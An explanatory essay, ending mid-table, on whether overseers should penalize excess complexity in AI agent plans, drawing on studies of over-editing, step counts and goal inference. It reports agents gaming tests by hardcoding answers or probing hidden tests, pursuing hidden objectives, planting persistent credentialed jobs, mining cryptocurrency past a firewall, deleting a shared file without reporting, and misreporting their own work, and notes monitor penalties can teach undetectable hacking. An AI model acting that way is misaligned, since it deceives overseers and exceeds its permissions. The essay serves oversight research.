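# Should Overseers Penalize Unnecessary Complexity in AI Agent Plans?

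## What does it mean to penalize a plan for unnecessary complexity?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents sometimes propose plans with more steps than the task seems to need. The extra steps may be harmless waste or sensible caution, or they may serve a purpose nobody asked for. An overseer is the person, organisation or system that approves, scores or stops an agent's work. One way it can respond to extra steps is with a complexity penalty, which takes points off a plan for the parts the task does not require. Whether that is a good idea depends largely on how agents behave in practice, especially how often honest agents take unnecessary steps and whether misbehaving agents take more.

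### A failing date parser

Suppose a software team has a function that turns text such as "3/4/2026" into a calendar date. One of the automated tests for this date parser fails, and the team asks an agent to fix it. A plain plan takes four steps:

1. Run the failing test and read the error.
2. Find the line in the parser that causes it.
3. Correct that line.
4. Run all the tests again.

The agent proposes nine. It keeps the four above and adds these:

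5. Write a new test for 29 February.
6. Write a new test for two-digit years.
7. Write a script that downloads the team's latest code and tests it.
8. Store a credential (here, an access token for the team's code repository) where the script can read it.
9. Schedule the script to run every night.

Many engineers would add the two tests without being told to. But the last three steps leave behind a program that keeps running after the task ends and has standing access to the team's code. The reason could be innocent, since many teams run their tests every night, but we can't tell from the list why the agent wants to.

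The nine steps are a plan, the sequence an agent proposes for a task. A trajectory is the record of what the agent then does, with the results. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an agent model called ROME, counts tool calls, file edits and feedback from the environment as parts of a trajectory, with the model's reasoning as an optional part. A trajectory can differ from the plan. For example, an agent that planned four steps may take a dozen if its first correction breaks another test and it has to start over.

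A model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. In the example, it might include the line "the test expects the day before the month, but the parser assumes the reverse". A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and predicts whether the agent is misbehaving. In the example, the monitor could be a second model that reads the nine steps and raises an alert when it reaches the stored credential.

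### Reward hacking and hidden objectives

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The agent in the example could edit the parser so that it returns the right answer only for the date in the failing test. The test would pass, but the parser would still be broken. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), which presents a set of programming problems designed to make cheating easy, classifies this kind of hardcoding as reward hacking, along with edits to the test files that make the tests easier to pass.

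The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were scored as failures, above 270 hours when they were scored as successes, and 71 hours when they were left out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, so the cheating kept the overseer from learning most of what the test was meant to measure.

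A model's own account of its behaviour can be unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their cheating after cybersecurity evaluations in which every model it analysed had attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about it. Thaman (2026), who built a benchmark for reward hacking, found chains of thought more informative, with an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick, tentative test in which a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, misreported numbers in its own code by enough to change what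 the solution did. Overseers therefore want evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account, and they can look for some of it in the shape of the plan.

A hidden objective is a goal that an agent pursues besides the assigned task and does not disclose. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a clear example, which researchers built on purpose. They taught a model that reward models, the AI graders that score answers during training, have 52 biases, all of them made up. One was that graders like any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it began exploiting others without being trained to. They also trained it never to admit why it did this. The model put chocolate where it did not belong and, if a user asked, said vaguely that chocolate added depth of flavor.

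The needless chocolate is a small piece of excess complexity, and here it did come from a hidden objective, but it was a weak clue on its own. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three identified the objective, and the key step was finding the training data that described the biases. The fourth team, which had no access to that data, failed.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) expresses such an agent's goal as its score on the task plus a weight times its score on some latent objective. At a weight of zero, the agent cares only about the task. If the date-parser agent also valued continued access to the repository, the nightly job would raise the second term without changing the first.

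### The penalized score

A complexity penalty puts a price on the extra steps. In its simplest form the overseer computes

U = R − λ · max(0, C(plan) − C(reference plan))

R is the reward for the result, say 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if they do not. C is a measure of complexity. The crudest measure counts steps, though an overseer could also count words of reasoning, files changed or permissions requested. The reference plan is a simple plan known to complete the task, here the four plain steps. The plan's C minus the reference plan's C is the excess complexity, and the "max" turns a negative difference into zero, so a plan shorter than the reference earns no bonus. λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of excess, which the overseer chooses. U is the score after the penalty.

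With λ at 0.05 and C as a count of steps, the arithmetic for the date parser looks like this:

| Plan | Steps | Excess | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four plain steps | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Plain steps and two new tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Plain steps and the nightly job | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.85 |
| All nine steps | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Read the test, hardcode its answer, run the tests | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

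A step count penalizes writing a test and storing a credential equally, by 0.05 each. A measure that gave extra weight to new permissions would penalize storing the credential more. The last row has a perfect score because R is wrong there (the tests pass but the parser does not work), and a length penalty does not correct R.

The choice of λ also matters. At 0.01, the nine-step plan loses only 0.05, which might have little effect on what the agent learns in training. Above 0.2, the same plan scores less than the zero an agent gets for doing nothing and leaving the test broken.

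The formula penalizes only complexity beyond what the task requires. Suppose the team asks the agent to replace the date parser across sixty files, and a competent plan for that takes 190 steps. A 190-step plan then has no excess, while the nine-step plan for the small repair has five steps too many. An overseer who penalized raw length would penalize the 190-step plan more heavily, and so would mostly punish agents for taking on hard work.

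A judgement of excess is therefore only as good as the reference plan it relies on. Supplying that plan is easy for a broken parser but may be impossible for a problem that nobody has solved. The reference plan also depends on the wording of the request. If the team had written "fix this and make sure it never breaks again", the reference plan would include the two new tests and perhaps the nightly run, but the stored credential would still need a justification.

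### Three uses of the signal

An overseer can use the same number to train the agent, to choose between plans, or to decide what a person should read.

In training, the overseer gives the agent U instead of R. Plans with excess steps then receive less reward, and over many attempts the agent becomes less likely to produce them. Developers already use penalties this way against reward hacking. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, in which a monitor flags a trajectory and the flag lowers its reward. They also note that monitors make errors and that a model trained under this penalty can learn to hack in ways the monitor cannot detect. Similarly, an agent penalized for its step count could pack the whole nightly job into one long command and bring its nine steps down to seven.

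Choosing between plans does not change the agent. The overseer asks for several plans and runs the one with the highest U, or rejects any plan whose U falls below some threshold. If the agent offered both the four-step and the nine-step plan, the overseer would run the four-step one. The ROME developers filtered finished trajectories in a similar way. They checked whether each trajectory passed its tests, then examined it for infinite loops and redundant operations, and used the trajectories that passed both checks as training data. Their method borders on training, since the selected trajectories shaped the next version of the agent.

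A complexity flag sends a plan to closer review without changing the reward or the choice of plan. A reviewer looking at the date-parser plan would see five steps beyond the reference, probably approve the tests, and ask what the credential is for. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a flag served the same purpose. Researchers gave agents a second task to carry out alongside the assigned one, and another model read the agents' actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be pursuing something extra. That monitor looked for the side task directly instead of counting steps.

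Review takes people's time, so the value of a flag depends on the base rate of misbehavior, meaning how common it is before anyone looks at the particular plan. This rate differs enormously among current agents. The security firm Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the extremes as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reviewer working with GPT-6.2 Astra would need a very discriminating flag to find any cheating.

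### The case for a penalty and the case against

The main argument for a penalty is that unnecessary steps may serve another goal. During ROME's training, a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers matched the alerts to episodes in which the agent was running code. They found that it had connected to an outside computer in a way that can bypass a firewall, and had used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks. Ordinary network security led to the discovery, but a comparison with a reference plan might also have identified these steps.

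Supporters can add that simple plans are easier to check. Four steps take a minute to read, and a stored credential is easier to spot among four steps than among forty. Overseers also usually have a record to check. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived to some degree, but in none did it effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs.

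However, honest agents often take unnecessary steps. Gabor and colleagues saw Google's Gemini agent delete the test script in six runs, though no task called for it and the agent's solution was correct every time. They attribute the habit to training that taught the agent to clean up after itself. If such habits are common, the agents penalized or flagged will mostly be ones that are doing their job.

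Hacks may also be simple. In a Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Other cheating takes more effort. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every copy of the answer from a set of coding tasks, and nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history, then in the raw storage beneath that history, then across the whole file system.

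The remaining objection is that a complexity penalty might make an agent perform worse. Researchers already use the term "legibility tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a model's work easier to check. An agent penalized for every step may leave out the test for 29 February or, on a harder problem, the exploration that would have led it to the answer.

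## How is unnecessary work measured, and how much of it do ordinary agents do?

Before researchers can measure whether ordinary agents do a lot of unnecessary work, they have to decide what counts as unnecessary. At least four measures are available, and they can give different results for the same plan.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the number of steps the agent takes divided by the number in a reference plan, or by the number a person took. The nine-step plan for the date parser scores 9/4, or 2.25. Some overseers might count words of reasoning instead, although the amount a model writes is not a direct measure of its effort.

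Size is almost as simple, and for code it usually means the number of lines changed. Suppose the correct repair changes two lines, the two new tests add 12, and the nightly script, with its schedule and credential, adds 40. The full plan then changes 54 lines, 27 times as many as the repair alone. The script is both the suspicious part and the longest here, but length is not a reliable sign of suspicious work, because a stored credential can take up a single line and a thorough set of tests can run to hundreds.

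Programmers also use cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent routes through a piece of code. For a single function, that is the number of decision points (each "if" or loop) plus one. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the measures that a benchmark could compute automatically to show how hard an agent's code will be to maintain. It gives odd results for plans, though. The nine-step plan stores a credential but has no decision points, so it scores 1, the same as the plain four-step plan. Adding a sensible precaution to the plain plan, such as "if any test fails, go back to step 2", would raise its score to 2.

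In the removal test, the overseer deletes one piece of the work and checks whether the task still succeeds. If it does, the piece was unnecessary. The idea comes from delta debugging, a technique that takes an input that crashes a program and finds a smaller one that still crashes it.

| Measure | Four plain steps | All nine steps | What the overseer has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, divided by the reference plan's | 1.0 | 2.25 | A reference plan |
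| Lines changed | 2 | 54 | A reference change |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 1 | A reference plan or a threshold |
| Lasting changes that pass the removal test | 1 of 1 | 1 of 6 | A test of success |

(Planning theorists have a further measure, description length, which is the number of bits it takes to write a plan down. It matters mainly as a cost of planning.)

### The removal test on the date parser

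The last row of the table needs explanation because the obvious way to apply the removal test to a plan gives the wrong result. The parser still works without step 4, the final run of all the tests, so checking the work counts as unneeded. Steps 1 and 2 also count as unneeded if we delete them once the agent knows which line to change. Only step 3 counts as needed, so this method classes three-quarters of even the reference plan as waste.

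The test makes more sense when applied to the changes a plan leaves behind. The nine-step plan leaves six: the corrected line, two new tests, the script, the credential and the schedule. Restoring the old line makes the original test fail again. Every original test still passes if any one of the other five changes is removed, so only one of the six is needed.

That result depends on the test of success. If the team had asked for nightly runs, success would include a run tonight, and removing any one of the script, the credential or the schedule would prevent it. Four of the six changes would then be needed, including the credential.

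The removal test also treats needed behavior as unnecessary if no test checks it. Suppose the agent's repair included a line that rejects impossible dates such as 31 April. If none of the team's tests includes an impossible date, the removal test would count that line as unnecessary, though most teams would want to keep it. The removal test's one advantage over the other three measures is that it doesn't require a reference plan, so an agent isn't penalized for finding a different but equally good solution.

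### How Microsoft researchers traced unneeded code

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, applied the removal test to 7,660 trajectories from 18 models. All three work at Microsoft. They call their procedure Delta Residue Attribution, and it has four stages:

1. Replay the agent's edits on the original files, recording which step last wrote each line. The researchers drop any trajectory whose replay does not end in exactly the patch (the set of changes) that the agent submitted.
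2. Split the patch into units. A unit is a continuous block of changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one unit.
3. Label the step that wrote each unit as debugging, fixing or cleanup. Two fixed rules settle the easy cases and a language model labels the rest.
4. Undo each unit on its own and run the task's tests again.

The score at the end is called necessity precision, or NP. Write S for the finished code, S ⊖ u for the same code with unit u undone, and O for the check, which returns 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Then

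n(u) = 1 − O(S ⊖ u)

NP = (1/|U|) · Σ n(u)

where U is the set of all units in the patch. A unit has n(u) = 1 if undoing it makes the tests fail, and NP is the share of units for which that is true. The paper's own example is also a date parser, one that crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. An imaginary agent submits the fix along with a type check, a renamed variable and a line of debugging output. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so NP is 1/4.

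An NP of 1 means that no single unit can be removed, but the patch may still not be as small as possible, because some units can only be removed together. If an agent adds a function and a line that calls it, deleting the function alone breaks the program, so the function looks needed even when the task required neither. Conversely, two safeguards against the same problem can both look unneeded because either one is enough, even though the patch needs one of them. Finding the smallest patch would mean trying every combination of units, which is over a million combinations for a patch with 20 units, while the removal test needs only 20 runs.

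The trajectories came from GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Most of them (6,728) solved tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python problems from real software projects. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. The researchers used only trajectories in which the agent solved the task, and they applied the same removal test to the human developers' patches.

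### What the agents left behind

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but most of the surplus was tests. The comparison leaves out the developers' own tests, which the benchmark stores separately from their fixes. Outside test files, the ratio falls to 1.09. For program code alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed slightly fewer lines of code than the developers.

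Goel and colleagues count an edit as "extra" if it changes a test file or was not needed to pass the task's tests. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. The tests were mostly useful work, which many teams would welcome. To check their quality, the researchers planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the agents' code. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught about a fifth of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

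Agents' code had an average NP of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for developers' code. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no significant difference, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more.

An NP of 0.887 means that about 11% of the code units in an average patch were unneeded, but this average somewhat understates the amount of unneeded code. More than half of the agents' patches contain only one unit, which always counts as needed because undoing it would undo the whole fix. In patches with two or more units, about a quarter of the code was unneeded, for agents and developers alike.

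Most of the unneeded code affected the program's behavior. The researchers had a model write small scripts that called the code with and without each of 3,559 unneeded units. The behavior changed for 89% of the units, for example because the unit raised or suppressed an error on similar inputs. The other 11% had no effect, such as a second check for something the program had already checked. A reviewer therefore can't skip a piece of code just because the tests pass without it.

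Agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded units during debugging steps, and 83% in steps where they were writing what they presented as their solution. Agents run many experiments before reaching a fix, but they usually remove the leftover code, so a long trajectory can still end in a patch with little clutter.

### A stricter check reverses the comparison

The comparison with developers is unreliable because the task's tests leave so much behavior unchecked. By those tests, 33% of the developers' own code units were unneeded. Some of those units may be waste, but many probably implement behavior that the developers wanted and nobody tested.

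Goel and colleagues therefore tried a stricter check. For each unit that could be removed without failing the tests, they ran the scripts on three versions of the program: the agent's full patch, the same patch without the unit, and the developers' patch. They counted the unit as needed if the developers' version behaved like the full patch, which was true of 35.5% of these units. For another 44.6%, the developers' version behaved like the patch without the unit, which suggests that the agent had added behavior nobody requested.

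The same scripts allow a more lenient standard too, on which a unit is needed if removing it changes the program's behavior in any way. The ranking depends on which standard we choose:

| A code unit counts as needed if… | Agents' average NP | Developers' average NP |
|---|---|---|
| the task's tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| the tests fail, or the developers' version shares its behavior | 0.925 | 0.970 |
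| the tests fail, or its removal changes behavior at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Agents lead the developers by 2.3 percentage points on the first standard, trail by 4.5 on the second, and lead by 0.8 on the third. The second standard favors the developers because it compares each patch's behavior with that of their own patch, which is also why their score is the same in the last two rows. An agent that handles an untested case sensibly, but differently from the developers, gets no credit. The removal test doesn't need a reference solution, but the attempt to compensate for weak tests reintroduced one.

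Agents probably write about as much unneeded code as developers do, and perhaps somewhat more. The data don't support the claim that they write far more.

### Longer tasks and stronger models

DeepSWE tasks involve building whole features, and their patches have about six times as many units. The mix of extra edits also changes, with code making up 58% and tests only 26%. Average NP for code was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, so about a fifth of the code in an average patch from either group was unneeded.

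The relation between ability and unneeded code also differs between the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate was almost unrelated to its NP, with a rank correlation of −0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Claude left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

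If that pattern holds, a penalty on unneeded code would fall hardest on the models that are best at long tasks. But the evidence comes from only 17 models, and the tests miss part of what the developers wrote. Stronger models might be adding clutter, or they might be handling more cases that nobody tests. The tests miss even more on a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where passing them required only about half of the developers' own code, so a score against them is very weak evidence of waste.

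### Can an overseer simply delete the excess?

An overseer who could remove unneeded code automatically would have less reason to penalize it. Goel and colleagues tried several ways to do this without the benchmark's hidden tests, and judged the results by the stricter check.

In a self-audit, the model was asked to justify every block of its finished patch and drop the ones it could not justify. Pruning undid a unit whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. For patches where both methods were available, a third measure kept only the cuts that the two agreed on.

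| Method | Share of cuts that were really unneeded | Share of unneeded code found | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Cuts that both methods agreed on | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Pruning deletes most of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it deletes was needed, and about one patch in nine stops working. It also could be used on only 2,495 patches, because the rest had no suitable tests. The self-audit does less damage but misses nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed barely helped, raising NP from 0.700 to 0.710 on the patches concerned, because most of the unneeded code had already been written.

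The self-audit also depends on the agent's willingness to report its own unnecessary work. Relying on that may be reasonable for clutter, but an agent that had added the nightly job for reasons of its own would presumably justify the job rather than report it as unnecessary.

### What makes patches longer

The removal test identifies unneeded code but does not explain why the agent wrote it. Wang and colleagues looked for the reasons in successful SWE-bench Verified patches that were longer than the developers' versions. They removed test changes, new files and anything that was not Python, then asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to assign each patch one or more of five causes.

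| Cause | What it covers | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | The same fix in more words, such as extra intermediate variables | About 60% |
| Scope creep | Changes beyond the request | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | Error handling and checks that the developers left out | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Comments that explain obvious code | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering | New layers or options that the fix does not need | About 10% |

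The judges found scope creep, the category that seems most relevant to an overseer, in at least half of the longer patches. But their instructions defined it broadly, covering not only features that nobody requested but also reformatting existing code, reordering imports and removing unrelated comments. The judges also had to assume that the developers' patch was ideal and name at least one cause for every longer patch, so they could not answer that the agent's extra code was justified. The percentages are best read as a description of how agents' patches differ from developers' patches, not as a judgment of which were better.

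Wang and colleagues also report that agents' patches are consistently longer than the developers', even with tests removed, while the Microsoft study by Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote slightly less code than the developers. Differences in how the teams measured size may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues averaged the length ratios of individual patches, so a few very long patches can raise the average, and they counted characters, including comments. Goel and colleagues compared total lines of code, excluding comments. The studies also used different models and agent software. Neither found much connection on this benchmark between a model's success rate and how much excess length or unneeded code it produced.

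The judges also found differences that the tests missed, which is a reason not to rely on tests alone. Of the patches that passed every test, both models flagged 57% as behaving differently from the developers' version in some way. About a fifth lacked something the developers had included, and more than a tenth contained unrelated changes.

### Extra steps in computer use

Researchers can examine a finished patch piece by piece more easily than they can clicks and keystrokes in a desktop program, so studies of agents that operate computers mostly count steps.

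For *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) wrote out the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of 369 desktop tasks. The average length ranged from 2.8 actions for tasks in an image editor to 13.2 for tasks in a spreadsheet. The paper reports that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. An earlier version gave a range of 1.4 to 2.7, which *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) quotes.

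The newer figures are not plain ratios of steps. They come from dividing an agent's success rate by an efficiency score:

WES = (average over all tasks of r · human steps / agent steps) × (1 − average steps on failed tasks / step limit)

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks, always taking exactly twice as many steps as a human, and uses half of its step limit whenever it fails. The first factor is 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 and the second is 0.5, so the score is 0.1. Dividing the success rate by the score gives 4, although the agent took only twice as many steps as a human on the tasks it solved. The upper figure of 4.3 also uses a reference that counts several actions, such as clicking on a field, typing and pressing Enter, as one step.

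Cristescu and colleagues built 226 tasks in imitations of office software and compared the number of steps five agents took with the number people took. On simple tasks, which took people 5.6 steps on average, the agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many. On complex tasks, which took people 41.4 steps, they took 1.2 to 2.1 times as many.

Newer agents can come much closer to the number of steps a person takes. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 short tasks, each involving a single part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. In two of the four setups, the median agent run matched the human step count exactly. But even the fastest combination of model and setup took 3.7 times as long as a person, so an overseer that counts steps could rate a run as efficient when its time would suggest otherwise.

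ComponentBench also shows how much of the excess can come from an agent's tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did the same tasks in two setups, one that listed the elements on the page and one that gave it only a screenshot. With the list, it solved 83.1% of the tasks, and about 80% of those solutions took no more steps than the human's. With only the screenshot, it solved 48.9%, and about 39% of those solutions were that short. The share of solutions that took more than five times as many steps as the human's rose from about 3% to 21%. The model's goals were the same in both setups, but it had more trouble hitting the right spot on the screen when it had only the screenshot.

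The human reference is rough. One person did each task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter attempt. Guan and colleagues call this a practical reference and do not claim it is close to the shortest possible route. Two other people's attempts differed from it only slightly, but an agent that can read the page's underlying structure may have shortcuts that no person would use.

### Failed runs are longer

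Runs tend to be longest when the agent is failing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, gave six web agents 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The agents took noticeably more steps on tasks they failed, and for three of the six, failures took nearly twice as many steps as successes. The extra steps came mainly from repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows.

The later studies found similar behavior. In ComponentBench, 55.8% of failed runs ended with the agent repeating the same action. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that had to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. It correctly decided to click on the list of search engines, but the component that turns such decisions into screen coordinates kept giving coordinates for the row of tabs. The agent spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops like this and never finished. A monitor that flagged long trajectories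 would catch many such runs. This would help an overseer stop hopeless runs early, but it wouldn't reveal anything about hidden objectives.

Extra steps can also accompany good work. On the tasks they solved, five of the six web agents used about as many steps as a person. OpenAI's Operator used 2.6 times as many as a person and had the highest success rate, 61.3%. Xue and colleagues saw it explore websites at length, recheck the task's requirements and correct its own search filters. Some of the exploring may have been avoidable, since Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 56.3% of the tasks while using about as many steps as a person. But a penalty on steps would also have penalized Operator's checking.

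### What these rates mean for an overseer

Excess is too common in ordinary work to be much of a warning by itself. In the Microsoft study, 81.5% of the agents' successful SWE-bench Verified patches edited a test file. Suppose one patch in 100 came from a misbehaving agent, all of those patches edited a test file, and an overseer flagged every patch that did. A flagged patch would then have a 1.2% chance of coming from a misbehaving agent, barely above the 1% chance for any patch. Flagging a rarer kind of excess would work better, if misbehaving agents produce it.

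The amount of excess is also a poor guide to which parts deserve attention. Goel and colleagues tested how well different measures identify code outside every function the developers touched. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the size of a unit scored 0.478 and the removal test scored 0.718. But fewer than half of the units that the removal test marked as unneeded were outside those functions, and human reviewers have not yet judged whether they would remove the marked units.

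Knowing what the extra work consists of helps more. Tests, comments and repeated clicks account for a large part of the excess in these studies, and all have ordinary explanations. Unrequested changes in behavior deserve a closer look, though they are also common. But the studies' categories are too coarse for an overseer worried about hidden objectives. A reordered import and a stored credential would both count as scope creep, and both would fail the removal test. To tell them apart, someone has to check what each piece does, especially whether it gives the agent new access or keeps running after the task ends.

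## When does a detour reveal another goal?

One way to infer the purpose of a piece of work is to ask which goal would justify the effort. If a colleague walks from the second floor to the canteen on the first by way of the fifth, we assume they had something to do on the fifth. This reasoning rests on the rationality principle, the assumption that agents (people or machines) pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe about the world. Liu and Spelke (2017) note that psychologists have long proposed that this principle is key to how people understand one another. Roboticists use it in reverse, exaggerating a robot's movements so that people can tell sooner what the robot is reaching for.

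A script, a stored credential and a nightly schedule are an inefficient way to make a test pass. By the rationality principle, they are evidence that the date-parser agent has a goal besides repairing the parser. The strength of that evidence depends on how efficient the agent normally is and what other goals it might plausibly have.

### How people read detours

Infants seem to apply the principle before they can talk. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe an experiment in which a small circle on a screen repeatedly reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. After the researchers removed the rectangle, infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the new straight path. Psychologists usually read longer looking as surprise. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning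 in infancy*, argue that one-year-olds can apply the principle without attributing thoughts to the circle. An overseer can likewise ask what goal an agent's steps serve without deciding whether the agent has desires.

A detour can also be a sign of an obstacle. In an experiment from *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, 12-month-olds who saw a detour inferred that something hidden was in the way, though 9-month-olds did not. Similarly, an agent may avoid the obvious edit because of an obstacle the overseer can't see, such as lacking permission to change that file.

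A detour may also be a way to get information. In *Infants' interpretation of information-seeking actions*, Varga, Csibra and Kovács showed 24 infants, aged 14 months, a ball that regularly approached a toy duck. The duck and another object jumped into separate boxes, and the ball climbed a ladder from which it could see which box held the duck. In one version, the ball had already seen where the duck went, so it had no need to climb. Infants looked at the final frame of that version for 18.2 seconds on average, compared with 13.1 seconds when the ball needed to look. This evidence is early, since pupil size did not differ significantly and the researchers had not yet ruled out other explanations.

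In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned the principle into a mathematical model. Inverse planning predicts how an agent would probably act for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the agent's actions. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move around a wall and rated which of three goals it was heading for. People rated a goal as less likely if the dot went around the wall when a gap offered a shortcut to that goal. The same path around a solid wall did not lower the goal's rating.

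In another experiment, 23 people watched a dot follow paths that bent on the way to a visible goal. They were more confident that the dot had a subgoal when the bend was larger, and when paths from different starting points bent through the same place. A model that allowed for one subgoal predicted their answers well, with a correlation of 0.96, while a model with only a final goal did not predict them at all (−0.03). But Baker and colleagues warn that an observer could explain any random wobble by inventing enough subgoals. To prevent this, their model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability. The experiments measured what people infer about a dot, not how often such inferences are right about a real agent.

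### Putting a number on a detour

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) gives a formula for the same inference that an overseer can apply to any task with a list of possible goals and a cost for each step. For observed steps O and a possible goal G, the overseer finds two plans that reach G. The first is the lowest-cost plan that includes all of O, and the second is the lowest-cost plan that leaves out at least one step in O. D is the cost of the first plan minus the cost of the second.

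The formula assumes that an agent is less likely to choose a plan the more it costs. A plan of cost c gets a weight of exp(−βc), where β (beta) is a positive number that expresses how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Dividing the weight of the plan with O by the sum of both weights gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · D))

If D is zero, an agent pursuing G is equally likely to take the observed steps or avoid them. If D is positive, the steps are a detour for that agent, so the probability that it takes them falls below a half. If D is negative, avoiding the steps would be the detour, so the probability rises above a half. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with the prior probability of each goal.

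Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with an agent that wanders across a grid toward one of six goals. Their earlier method, which kept only the goals for which the agent's path could be part of an optimal plan, would have ruled out all six. The new method ranks the goals. A, B and C rank highest until step 3, C and D rank highest after step 7, and only E, the true goal, is left after step 11.

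They also tested the formula in six domains, including one where the observer has to guess a network intruder's aim from a list of 15. With half of the actions visible and an exact planner, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely. In four of the domains, including the intrusion one, the observed actions came from optimal plans. The other two had wasteful agents but only two or three possible goals, so these results are weak evidence about wasteful agents with many possible goals.

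### The credential steps

Suppose that every step costs 1 and that O is the last three steps of the nine-step plan: write the script, store the credential and schedule the script.

If the agent's goal is only to fix the test, the lowest-cost plan with these steps has a cost of 7 and the lowest-cost plan without them has a cost of 4, so D is 7 − 4 = 3.

If the agent's goal is to fix the test and keep access to the code, the plan with these steps again costs 7. Suppose the next-best way to keep access, perhaps requesting a new account, brings the total to 10. Then D = 7 − 10 = −3.

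The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the steps are under the second goal than under the first. The two values of D are equal and opposite and differ by 6, so the ratio simplifies to exp(6β/2), or exp(3β). Suppose also that one agent in a thousand wants to keep access, a prior of 0.1%, and that the rest want only to fix the test.

| β | Chance that an agent with the plain goal takes the three steps | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent wants to keep access |
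|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 1.8 | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 4.5 | 0.45% |
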